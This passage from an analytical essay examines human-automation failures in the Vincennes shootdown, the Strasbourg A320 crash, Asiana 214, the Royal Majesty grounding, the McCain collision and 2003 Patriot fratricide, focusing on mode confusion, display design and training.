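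The difference matters because a captain who thinks an aircraft is harmless to his own ship has less reason to interrupt another ship's engagement than one who thinks it is full of passengers. Two of his crew, however, recalled recognising the aircraft as the regular Iran Air flight. One of them said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.

If Cox is right about Carlson's reasoning, Carlson trusted the Aegis system. Its data were accurate, but he had no way of knowing that the crew's spoken reports no longer matched them.

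The observations of the Sides crew show that there was good reason at the time to doubt the F-14 label. The comparison with the Vincennes is imperfect, because the Sides was not fighting gunboats, the aircraft was not flying straight at it, and its equipment was different.

### Expectation, displays and organisation

Fogarty put much of the blame on stress and expectation. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist advised him that the tactical information coordinator might have unconsciously distorted the data to fit his belief that he was tracking an F-14. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment".

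At 06:50, the crew had good reason to suspect that the aircraft was an F-14. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. On each of the two previous days, an F-14 had begun a patrol from there at about 07:00 UTC, close to Flight 655's takeoff time. US ships in the area had issued 150 challenges in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft.

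Later evidence did little to strengthen the identification of the aircraft as an F-14. By Fogarty's figures, an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400, so the airliner's true speed fitted either. Rogers gave too much weight to its failure to answer warnings. Cox counts ten warnings, seven of them on the military distress frequency, and the Navy had told arriving ships in a briefing that commercial aircraft would not answer on that frequency. The other three went out on the international distress frequency while the pilots were busy with take-off and air traffic control, and did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

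Expectation is a plausible explanation, but it is hard to test because unconscious distortion could account for any false report. The medical advisers also arrived after the formal hearings had closed. Dotterway thought stress mattered less than the inquiry did. The two views can be reconciled, since a false report could start with a swapped number or a misplaced IFF patch, and people could then accept it without checking because it matched what they expected.

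*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes as one of four case studies for the theory that military accidents can result from a disconnect between the people who use software and those who develop it. Fogarty's recommendations give this theory some support. He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the IFF patch follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show "ascending" or "descending" and to separate crucial information from the rest. The Navy returned to this problem in its later decision-support research. Fogarty also noted that the tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were designed mainly for the open ocean, where a ship has more time.

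Crowe's statement that Aegis "performed as designed" therefore does not settle whether the design suited the Gulf. A trend arrow would have made the later error easier to catch, but its absence cannot fully explain the error, because the crew had read the same displays correctly a minute or two earlier.

The way the crew was organised removed another chance to catch the error. Rogers had put an experienced officer beside him in charge of the air picture, but that officer also had to report on the air and surface battles to the task force commander by radio. The anti-air warfare coordinator, who would normally have managed the air defence, was left working largely as a console operator, and he had learned the post only through on-the-job training. The tapes show that he pressed "engage" four times while his console was prompting him to select a weapon. The tactical information coordinator,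 who thought he was weak, began to take the lead.

The experienced officer accepted the petty officers' reports and passed them to Rogers. He testified that he "had no reason to doubt them." Crist pointed out that a quick look at the console in front of the officer would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

Three others in the room supported the belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe was not sure that they had reached it independently. If they had all heard the same voice on the same circuit, their agreement added almost no evidence. In June 1980, by contrast, the officers at Strategic Air Command could check a second display that bypassed the faulty chip. On the Vincennes, the correct height was available at any console, but nobody was assigned to compare it with what people were saying. Dotterway calls this a lack of "negative feedback", a signal that corrects a system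 when it drifts. The officer who jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" came close to providing such a signal, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the engagement continued.

Cox reports that some naval officers thought the trouble had begun earlier, when Rogers aggressively pursued the gunboats and left himself little time to think. None of the other explanations accounts for why the ship was in a gun battle under an airway.

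### Did Aegis label the aircraft?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the Vincennes as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. The paper, citing *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), states that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. An article from the Stanley Center claims the opposite, that Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted it too much.

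The Fogarty report supports neither claim. People, rather than Aegis, chose the labels on the track. One operator entered "unknown assumed enemy" at 06:47, because standing orders required that label for every track from Iran. Another tagged the track as an F-14 at about 06:50. The ship had a rule for labelling some tracks automatically, but it applied to aircraft above 55,000 feet flying faster than 1,150 knots. Crowe wrote that nobody had claimed Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to judge this.

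Aegis displayed the aircraft's correct height, speed, course and IFF code. All were consistent with an airliner, but none was enough to identify the aircraft. Even the Mode III reply was ambiguous, because Iranian military aircraft also used that mode and sometimes followed civil air routes.

The crew therefore had no correct recommendation to reject, as in algorithm aversion, and no wrong one to accept. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, they mostly drew false conclusions from correct data. The error with the misplaced IFF patch was closer to mode confusion, because the patch's position determined which aircraft a displayed code could have come from.

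General advice to trust the machine more would have been ambiguous on the Vincennes. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data, so more trust in the altitude readings would have helped, but trusting the "F-14" label on the large screen more would have made things worse.

### Whether a correct reading would have prevented the launch

Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", but Crowe considered it unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still attack, and that without the F-14 label it would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". According to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told reporters that the errors were "not crucial" to the decision. Fogarty's panel had recommended a letter of censure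 for the officer coordinating the ship's air defences, but Carlucci and Crowe took no action against anyone.

Carlucci and Crowe were defending the Navy in public, but their argument has some merit. Rogers had to decide before the aircraft came much closer than ten miles, and he had no proof that it was harmless. But he already believed it was an F-14 when it was 20 miles away, and he chose to wait. By the time he fired, the aircraft was closer and his crew had told him that it was diving. It is unclear from the record whether he would have fired without the report of a dive.

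Crist said he would have the guidance in the standing order corrected so that ships would no longer have to label every track from Iran an assumed enemy.

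## Mode confusion on the flight deck

An airline pilot usually steers by choosing an autopilot mode and dialling in a number, and the same number can mean different things in different modes. Near Strasbourg in 1992, the crew of an Airbus set a steep descent, probably believing they had set a gentle one. At San Francisco in 2013, the crew of a Boeing did not notice that the automation had stopped controlling their speed. Unlike the captain of the Vincennes, who depended on what other people told him, these pilots had the relevant instruments in front of them.

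### The descent towards Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 from Lyon flew into a mountain in darkness and cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) reconstructs the flight.

The captain had planned to approach the runway from the other end, but changed his mind when the controller warned of a delay. The new approach required the pilots to begin descending 11 nautical miles from a radio beacon and follow a fixed slope, which the captain worked out as 3.3 degrees. The controller gave them headings to fly back to the starting point, and the captain dialled these into the autopilot. The last turn left the aircraft to one side of the approach track. Both pilots were still correcting this when the captain began the descent at the required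 distance from the beacon.

The A320 had a single knob and a single window for setting two kinds of descent. In flight path angle mode the number was an angle in degrees, and in vertical speed mode it was a rate in hundreds of feet a minute. A separate button switched both the descent mode and the horizontal mode, so a pilot steering by heading was always in vertical speed mode. A pilot who forgot to press the button before setting an angle would set a rate instead. The window showed "-3.3" for 3.3 degrees and "-33" for 3,300 feet a minute, according to *Airbus A320-111*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

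The two settings can be compared with the formula that the aircraft's computer used:

tan(angle) = vertical speed / ground speed

At a ground speed of 145 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet a minute, so on a 3.3-degree slope it descends at 14,700 × tan 3.3°, or about 850 feet a minute. Descending at 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times that rate, would give a slope of almost 13 degrees at the same ground speed. The Air Inter aircraft was moving faster, at about 170 knots over the ground when the descent began, which gives a slope of about 11 degrees, the same angle the investigators estimated at impact.

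### Fifty-eight seconds

The Commission of Investigation gives the following sequence, with times counted back from the impact:

| Seconds before impact | Aircraft | Crew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 58 | Begins to descend from about 5,000 ft | |
| 44 | Passes 1,000 ft a minute | |
| About 40 | Vertical speed display turns amber | |
| About 37 | Settles at 3,300 ft a minute | |
| 32 | Drops below the correct slope | |
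| 28 | Reaches 192 knots | Captain extends the airbrakes |
| 18 | Passes a checkpoint about 550 ft too low | Neither pilot calls out the height |
| 16 | | Captain says "we'll have to watch it doesn't descend" |
| 1 | Automatic voice announces 200 ft | |

The captain noticed that the aircraft was going too fast and slowed it down, but he apparently did not ask why it was speeding up with its engines at idle. The commission suggests that he had checked the airspeed to see when he could extend the flaps further. If so, he read the airspeed but missed the amber warning on the same screen.

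The pilots would have felt little at first. The autopilot limited how sharply it began a descent, so commands for 1,050 and 6,000 feet a minute started with the same push, which lasted longer for the faster descent.

The displays showed better evidence, but in a form that was easy to overlook. The vertical speed needle stopped at 2,000 feet a minute, and beyond that the pilots had to read a two-digit number giving the speed in hundreds of feet a minute. At 3,300 feet a minute this number was "33", the same digits the captain had dialled. The letters naming the mode in the setting window were a third of the size of the numbers. Pilots learned to check each autopilot instruction on their main flight display, but it did not show the descent value they had selected.

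Both men were new to the A320. The captain had 8,806 flying hours but only 162 on this type, and the co-pilot had 61 on it. The commission cites a 1993 study by René Amalberti, who estimated that pilots need about 800 hours on such an aircraft to understand the limits of their knowledge of it.

The captain was also wary of the aircraft. Seven weeks earlier, another A320 had unexpectedly descended at 5,000 feet a minute while he was flying it, and he had overridden the autopilot. Nobody found an explanation. On an earlier flight on the day of the crash, he invited a colleague to the cockpit to discuss the incident. Yet on the crash flight he seems to have left the descent entirely to the autopilot. The commission explains this by distinguishing confidence in an aircraft from confidence in each of its functions. He could doubt the A320 in general but still rely on basic autopilot modes that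 resembled those he had used for years, so his wariness did not lead him to look at the right instrument.

The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground. According to the FAA, French officials had tested an early version in 1975 and found too many false alarms to justify making it compulsory. Air Inter took part in the trials and chose not to install it. Both decisions were defensible at the time, but the equipment improved. In the United States, accidents in which a crew flew an airworthy aircraft into the ground fell from an average of 2.8 a year in the five years before 1975 to between zero and two a year afterwards, although the warning system may explain only part of the drop. Air Inter had started buying the equipment for its A320s but had not yet installed any.

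### What the investigators could establish

The flight recorder did not store the autopilot's mode, and neither pilot mentioned it in the recorded conversation. The investigators had to infer it from how the aircraft moved.

The mode did not change during the final turn or the descent. Changing it while the aircraft was manoeuvring would have reset the autopilot's target and caused a jolt in the control surfaces, and the recording contained no such jolt.

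They then simulated the descent in each mode. In flight path angle mode, even the steepest setting, 9.9 degrees, produced only about 3,050 feet a minute. The recorded rate was well above this, and the autopilot normally kept within 50 feet a minute of its target. The autopilot would also be expected to ease off its initial push at about 2,250 feet a minute in vertical speed mode with a target of 3,300, but at about 1,965 in angle mode. On the recording, it eased off at about 2,250. The commission concluded that the aircraft was "almost certainly" in vertical speed mode.

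This is good evidence about the autopilot, but mode confusion depends on what the captain believed, and there is much less evidence about that. The commission considered two explanations "quite probable". In one, he thought he was setting an angle, either because he had forgotten to change the mode or because he had pressed the wrong button. An identical button, which displayed altitude in metres, was right next to the knob. In the other, he knew he was in vertical speed mode but dialled the number from his briefing out of habit, without thinking about its unit. Only the first is mode confusion, since the second would be a slip by someone who knew the mode.

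Some evidence favours the first explanation. Air Inter's procedure called for flight path angle mode on this type of approach, so if the captain meant to use vertical speed mode, he was departing from procedure without telling his co-pilot. But this crew often failed to announce mode changes, so his silence is weak evidence.

The investigators also considered whether he had twisted the knob quickly, intending to refine the setting later, and then forgotten to. One full turn added 3,200 feet a minute, so the movement was easy to make. They thought this less likely because a rough twist would have stopped at exactly 33 only by coincidence.

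An equipment fault remained possible. Eight months after the crash, Air Inter found a control panel on another A320 that sometimes sent the autopilot a different number from the one it displayed. The commission estimated that such faults occurred about once in a million flying hours, whereas crews confused the modes and failed to notice for some time about once in 100,000 hours. A corrupted number would also have had to match the briefed 3.3 by chance. A broken mode button would not require that coincidence, because the captain could have pressed it, assumed it had worked and then dialled in his angle. He would still have been wrong about the mode, but the equipment would have caused his mistake.

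The Commission of Investigation wrote in *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) that it could not establish the reason for the descent rate "with any degree of certainty", and it called a fault "very improbable". The FAA later described the crew's error as "highly probable", which is stronger than the commission's wording. Whichever explanation is right, the crew failed to notice that they were descending at four times the proper rate.

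Within a month of the crash, before the investigators had finished, French aviation authorities had warned airlines that pilots might confuse the two modes, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993). The window now shows vertical speed in full, as "-3300".

### Why certification did not find the problem

European regulators had tested the A320's cockpit before approving it. Observers recorded 81 crew errors in 50 test flights and thought a change to the aircraft or its procedures could prevent 12 of them. The commission found no sign in these records that pilots had misunderstood the modes.

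That result is weak evidence of safety. If crews confuse the modes without noticing about once in 100,000 hours, and each test flight lasted an assumed two hours, the expected number of such events in the whole programme was 0.001. Regulators would almost certainly have seen none, even with an unsafe design. They could have learned more by counting the confusions that pilots corrected quickly, because these were fairly common in A320 training.

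A special condition for the A320's certification required the aircraft to show the crew which autopilot mode was active, and did not accept the position of a button as sufficient. The aircraft displayed the mode in letters on two screens, but a busy crew could still miss them. Regulators judged that risk mainly by asking experienced pilots for their opinion. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) called for clearer criteria that took the likelihood of human error into account, and for experimental methods of testing against them.

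### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

The trouble began when the aircraft was well above the correct descent path and the captain selected an unsuitable autopilot mode, Airport Technology reports. In the airline's account, summarised by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, the aircraft made an unexplained climb and a pilot reduced the engines to idle to correct it. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to maintain a chosen speed, into a mode called "hold", in which it left the power where the pilot had set it. The aircraft then became too slow and too low, and the crew noticed too late.

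At Strasbourg, the autopilot carried out an instruction that probably differed from what the captain intended, while the crew at San Francisco relied on the autothrottle to control speed when it was no longer doing so. The second kind of error is hard to catch because there may be no immediate change when the automation stops. The speed falls gradually, and a pilot who believes the automation is controlling it has little reason to check.

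Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor their speed but argued that they had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain it. The airline wanted a design that would resume speed control automatically. KQED reports that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem.

The NTSB put the crew's conduct first, listing their mismanagement of the descent, the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control", and the crew's inadequate monitoring and delay in abandoning the landing. It also found that the complexity of the systems, and Boeing's inadequate description of them, had contributed. These findings are compatible with much of Asiana's argument. The pilots may have had both good reason to believe that the autothrottle was working and a duty to check the airspeed, which they could read directly.

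The NTSB's recommendations included a low-energy alert, a review of how regulators certify the 777's automatic flight systems, and more opportunities for Asiana pilots to fly by hand, according to ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco*.

### Automation surprises

Researchers call it an "automation surprise" when an operator fails to follow or anticipate what an automated system is doing, and the system then does something unintended. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a US Air Force review of the research, gives the example of an Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994, killing 264 people. The co-pilot had accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots kept trying to land and pushed the nose down with one set of control surfaces while the autopilot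 raised it with another. They did not work out what was opposing them. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed.

Automation surprises are common, and most are harmless. In survey research that Olson reviews, most pilots said their automation had surprised them. He gives several reasons. Some pilots misunderstand how the system works, while others learned the relevant rule in training but cannot recall it when they need it, particularly if they seldom use the function. Some systems also change mode without a command from the pilot.

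The way pilots monitor makes these surprises harder to catch. Pilots of older aircraft regularly scanned all their instruments. In highly automated cockpits, Olson reports, pilots tend instead to check the readings that should confirm what they expect. They can then notice when the automation does less than they asked, because the expected change is missing, but they can easily miss an extra action because they have no reason to look for it. For example, some flight computers delete all the height limits already programmed for the descent when a pilot enters a new landing runway. Pilots often fail to notice because they check the new runway and do not expect the limits to have changed.

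In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the computer page with the information they needed still missed a planted error. He blames the layout, which was crowded with similar-looking numbers. The figure leaves out pilots who never opened the page, so the share of all pilots who missed the error may have been higher. Simulator crews also face planted errors much more often than airline crews meet real ones, so the result is better evidence of how errors escape notice than of how often they do so in service.

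### Airbus and Boeing

Airbus and Boeing, the two largest makers of airliners, differ on how far a pilot should be able to overrule the aircraft. According to Kahn and colleagues, Airbus sets hard limits. The pilot can manoeuvre freely within them, but the computer blocks commands that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Boeing sets soft limits, which trigger warnings and resistance but which the pilot can override.

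Hard limits protect the aircraft when a pilot pulls too hard in an emergency, but one objection is that pilots may come to depend on them. Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice had caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot had switched off. The crew stalled the aircraft and, amid many other alerts, did not recognise the stall despite a warning. According to Kahn and colleagues, critics worried that Airbus's approach had eroded pilots' skills, much as Bainbridge had predicted for operators of automated plants. A different objection applies to the A300 at Nagoya, whose autopilot did not let the pilots override it by pushing on the controls.

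Soft limits let a competent pilot handle situations the designers did not foresee, but they don't stop a confused pilot from causing harm. At San Francisco, the crew had full authority over the engines and unknowingly used it to switch off the automatic speed control.

Kahn and colleagues use the Boeing 737 Max as their main example of failure on Boeing's side. Boeing added software to keep the aircraft stable and prevent stalls, but did not explain it well to pilots, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Pilots could override the software, but they did not respond as Boeing's safety analysis had assumed. The case is weak evidence against Boeing's general approach, since the company had arguably violated its own principle of designing for what pilots already know. It does show that being able to override a system is of little use to pilots who do not understand what the system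 is doing.

The manufacturers also differ in the feedback their controls give. On the A320, the thrust levers stay in one position while the computer changes the engine power. At Strasbourg they were still set to "climb" at impact, although the engines were at idle. On Boeing airliners, the autothrottle moves the levers, so a pilot can see or feel a change in power. That should help, but the Asiana crew still did not notice that their speed was falling.

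Neither approach to authority would have prevented the Strasbourg crash. The A320's protections guard against loss of control, and this aircraft was under control until it hit the mountain. One protection would have changed the autopilot's mode at 204 knots, but the aircraft did not reach that speed. A Boeing with the same knob and window could have descended just as steeply, because its pilots would have had no reason to overrule an autopilot they thought was flying the descent they intended.

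Accident records do not settle which approach is better. Kahn and colleagues note that both companies' aircraft are very safe, so there are few crashes to compare, and those few also reflect differences in training, airlines and routes.

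## Mode confusion on the ship's bridge

Ships' officers can mistake the modes of their equipment, as pilots do. In 1995, the satellite receiver on the cruise ship Royal Majesty lost its antenna connection and began estimating the ship's position. The officers thought it was still measuring the position, and the error grew for about 33 hours until the ship ran aground. In 2017, the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain thought their steering had failed when control of it had only moved to the next console. The ship was in a collision less than four minutes later, and ten sailors died.

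### A receiver that stopped measuring

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to a cable on the bridge roof that connected the GPS receiver to its antenna. The cable lay unprotected where crew members sometimes walked, and someone had painted over it at least twice. About an hour into the voyage it came loose, and investigators could not establish why.

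Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. Raytheon, the manufacturer, had designed the receiver in the 1980s, when the satellite network was incomplete and sailors commonly used dead reckoning, so this was a sensible way to fill gaps in coverage. But the estimate left out the effect of wind and current. A wind from the east-northeast pushed the ship sideways at an average of about half a knot, and after 33 hours it was 17 nautical miles west of where the receiver placed it.

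In this silent fallback, the receiver lost its main input, switched to a poorer one and kept producing coordinates that looked the same as before. It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm, and showed "SOL" and "DR" (for "solution" and "dead reckoning") on a screen about three inches high. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, so the officer on watch probably could not hear it. It also had a switch for a loud external alarm, which the installer had not connected.

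The officers testified that they knew what the letters meant and had seen them on earlier voyages, but had not seen them on this one. They were plotting the ship's position every hour from coordinates on the same small screen. The NTSB concluded that they had apparently read the numbers without attending to the letters.

### Why the checks agreed with the error

The receiver sent its position to the autopilot with a flag marking it as invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read the flag, because its designers expected a receiver without satellites to send blank data or stop sending. Raytheon's designers had assumed that any connected device would read the flag. The industry's data standard had no agreed way to signal that a satellite receiver had switched to dead reckoning, but the NTSB thought STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the flag.

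As another safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position, compared it with the receiver's position and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. This worked when the receiver was using satellites. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed sensor, so they agreed almost perfectly and were wrong by the same amount. At half a knot, the ship drifted 200 metres in about 13 minutes. Comparing the autopilot's position with the ship's true position would have set off the alarm on the first afternoon.

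The crew could have made a better comparison using Loran-C, a separate system on board that found the ship's position from radio stations on land. GPS and Loran-C normally agreed to within about a mile near Bermuda and about 500 metres near the American coast, so the drift would have stood out within hours. But the autopilot could use only one receiver at a time, and the second officer regarded Loran-C as a backup in case GPS failed.

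The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems' positions at five and six o'clock on the second afternoon and found them about a mile apart. His account is hard to reconcile with the drift, which at its average rate would have put them about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB found no sign of a Loran-C fault and concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

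The captain had his officers plot the ship's position by hand on a paper chart. The plots matched the electronic map every time because the officers took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. The paper chart was therefore not an independent check, unlike the direct sensor lines of June 1980.

The officers' confidence had some basis in experience. When the ship had received poor satellite signals before, its position on the map had jumped about and the loud alarm had usually sounded. Every earlier GPS failure they are known to have met had given such obvious signs, so they had learned to expect them. The NTSB, borrowing a term from the researchers Wiener and Curry, calls the result a "primary/backup inversion", in which people stop reading the main indicator and wait for the backup alarm.

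### Buoys, lights and white water

As the ship approached the shipping lanes to Boston, the officers began to receive evidence independent of GPS. At 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target at the time, bearing and distance at which he expected the first buoy of the lanes. Glare on the water kept him from confirming it by eye, but he accepted it as that buoy. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck and was about 15 miles from the one he expected. Such a match would have been reasonable grounds for confidence if he had known how easily another buoy could produce it.

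The second officer, who took over at 20:00, had less excuse. He never saw the next buoy, but when the master asked, he said he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". His lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights that were on Nantucket Island, and then blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged each report but took no action. His radar was on its six-mile range, and the twelve-mile range would have shown the island.

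The depth alarm could also have warned him. The crew normally set it to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but on this voyage it was still at zero, the harbour setting. According to the NTSB, a depth warning might have come as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The ship ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket at 22:25 with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, and the accident cost about $7 million.

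For most of the voyage, the officers' error was mode confusion, because they believed the receiver was in satellite mode and had no strong reason to think otherwise. By the last two hours it had become automation bias, as the second officer trusted the map over several observations that did not fit it. His false answer to the master was worse than either error, since it prevented the one check that a more experienced man was trying to make.

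The NTSB named overreliance on the automation as a probable cause, along with poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's inaction. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks of on-the-job training, with no exam. STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

### Three minutes in the Singapore Strait

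Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in one of the world's busiest waterways. The helmsman was controlling both the steering and the engines. To lighten the helmsman's load, the commanding officer, Alfredo Sanchez, ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles at the "lee helm", the console next to the helm.

Both consoles used touch screens, and the crew could steer the ship from either of them or from other stations, including one in the stern. In the normal mode, called computer-assisted manual, people at both stations had to act to transfer steering from one to the other. In backup manual mode, which the McCain was using, any station could take the steering by itself. Sanchez told investigators that this mode gave a more direct link to the steering and that "we were more comfortable in that configuration", according to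 The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019). Captains of similar ships had told him they sometimes preferred it too.

According to Professional Mariner's account of the NTSB report, the crew intentionally moved control of the port throttle to the lee helm at about 05:20, and steering control moved there as well at 05:20:39. The NTSB thought that someone at the lee helm had probably taken steering by accident, but nobody established who. Both sailors involved said they had been transferring thrust, according to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a summary of the official reports.

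The ship needed some starboard rudder to hold its course, so when the rudders moved from three degrees starboard to the centre, it began to turn left, towards the tanker. The helmsman's wheel did nothing, and he reported a loss of steering. That was a natural conclusion, and the steering system had set off alarms for several minor faults in the preceding days. But the steering was working throughout, and the sailor beside him had control of it.

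Pressing a large red button would have returned control to the helm and, according to the NTSB findings reprinted in PassageMaker, would probably have avoided the collision. The helmsman did not press it because he thought it would send steering control to the stern. The officer of the deck, who was running the watch, skipped that step of the emergency procedure because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode. This was a clear mode error, since the transfer had switched the system from backup manual to computer-assisted mode.

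Sanchez then ordered the ship to slow down. The two throttles were not "ganged", or linked, so the lee helmsman slowed only the port propeller. It dropped to 44 revolutions a minute while the starboard one stayed at 87, and the uneven thrust made the ship turn left faster. The mismatch lasted more than a minute and nobody on the McCain noticed it, although investigators who visited a similar destroyer found that displays of propeller speed were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge.

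At 05:23 the stern station took over steering, and control passed back and forth between it and the bridge over 26 seconds. While the stern had control, the rudders briefly swung hard to port. The Diplomat (2017) counts five transfers of steering in two minutes. The bridge regained control and turned to starboard less than a minute before the collision. Nobody had warned the tanker by radio, and its master had at first expected the destroyer to pass ahead of him. At 05:24 the tanker's bow tore a hole 28 feet across in the McCain's side. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

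### More time or a better first move

The officers of the Royal Majesty had a day and a half to check the Loran-C position, which would have taken about a minute. They did not check it because nothing made them think they needed to. More time would have helped little without an alarm or a routine that forced them to compare the Loran-C position with the one they were relying on.

The McCain's crew had the alarm but needed to work out the cause in about three minutes, near other ships, with a system they did not understand. In that position, the most useful action is one that works whatever the cause. An accident in August 2023 supports this. The cargo ship BBC Africa was leaving the Houston Ship Channel when its crew transferred steering between two stations on the bridge, and the rudder swung hard to port. Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2025) reports that the equipment had failed. The chief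 officer pressed the ordinary transfer button several times without success, and after about a minute the master regained control with the emergency override. The McCain's override would also have restored steering, even though its equipment had not failed. The BBC Africa still hit a moored ship, so a crew also needs to use the override early.

### Who or what was to blame

The Navy's first account, published in 2017, blamed the McCain collision primarily on "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance" (USNI News, *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report*, 2017). It also acknowledged that nobody on the bridge, including Sanchez, had proper training in using the console when steering failed. Sanchez pleaded guilty to negligence in 2018. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* instead identified the probable cause as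 the Navy's lack of oversight, which had led to poor training and inadequate procedures. It listed the crew's failure to follow the emergency procedure and their use of backup manual mode as contributing causes.

The two accounts agree on most of the facts, but the NTSB's is fairer to the crew. The crew did depart from the emergency procedure, but the ship's written instructions did not explain how to move steering from one bridge station to another, so they had no procedure to follow when they made the initial mistake. The two sailors handling the transfer, the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate of the watch, were on loan from a ship with a different control system. Soule notes that the McCain's qualification programme did not require sailors to show they could make a transfer.

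Fatigue probably mattered too. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the lee helmsman said he had not slept at all that night. Fatigue could explain why someone slipped on a touch screen or failed to notice a propeller's speed. It does not explain well why the helmsman believed what he did about the red button, since he presumably believed it when rested too.

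ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* makes the strongest case against the interface. Its journalists built a 3D replica of the consoles from manuals and photographs, and found it easy to miss which station controlled the steering and whether the propellers were linked. They wondered "how any amount of training could have been adequate". The replica is good evidence that the important settings were hard to notice, but it cannot show how often well-trained sailors would have missed them. The NTSB concluded more cautiously that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. According to Paradies (2019), it also found that the menus for transferring steering did not meet the Defense Department's human-factors standards.

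The interface and the choice of mode best explain how steering control moved without anyone intending it, while poor training best explains why the crew could not get it back.

The NTSB recommended that these destroyers use the computer-assisted modes except in emergencies, so that a transfer would again need two people and one sailor could not take the steering by accident. This might not have stopped this transfer, because the sailors at both stations were expecting a handover and each could have confirmed the wrong thing. Some civilian ships have simpler safeguards against slips. On the supply vessel Jack Edwards, a crew member normally had to press a button twice to take control, and a cover protected the emergency button, according to the NTSB's *Collision between Offshore Supply Vessel Jack Edwards and Cargo Vessel Julie C* (2025). Requiring a second press does little to prevent errors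 by someone who has misunderstood what the button transfers.

In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace the touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones, starting in the summer of 2020. The McCain returned to operations in June 2020, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. Neither the announcement nor the ship's return shows how many ships have the new throttles. The change should help with one of the errors of 2017, because a sailor can see and feel that one lever is further forward than the other, but it would not have shown the helmsman that the console beside him had control of the steering.

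## Patriot missile crews and the friendly-fire losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people aboard. In the first case, the Patriot crew's display showed a missile coming straight at them, and they fired in self-defence. In the second, an officer ordered launchers to be made ready, apparently without realising that the batteries were set to fire automatically once launchers were ready.

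### What the operators controlled

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van with two operators. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it controls permission to fire. Either the software or the operators can classify each track.

John Hawley, the Army psychologist who led the air defence primer cited earlier, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two engagement modes. Semi-automatic mode gives operators consent control, meaning nothing fires without their approval, while automatic mode gives them only a veto. In either mode, an operator can abort the missile in flight. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement short of halting it.

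An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft also fly and are easier to confuse with missiles. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

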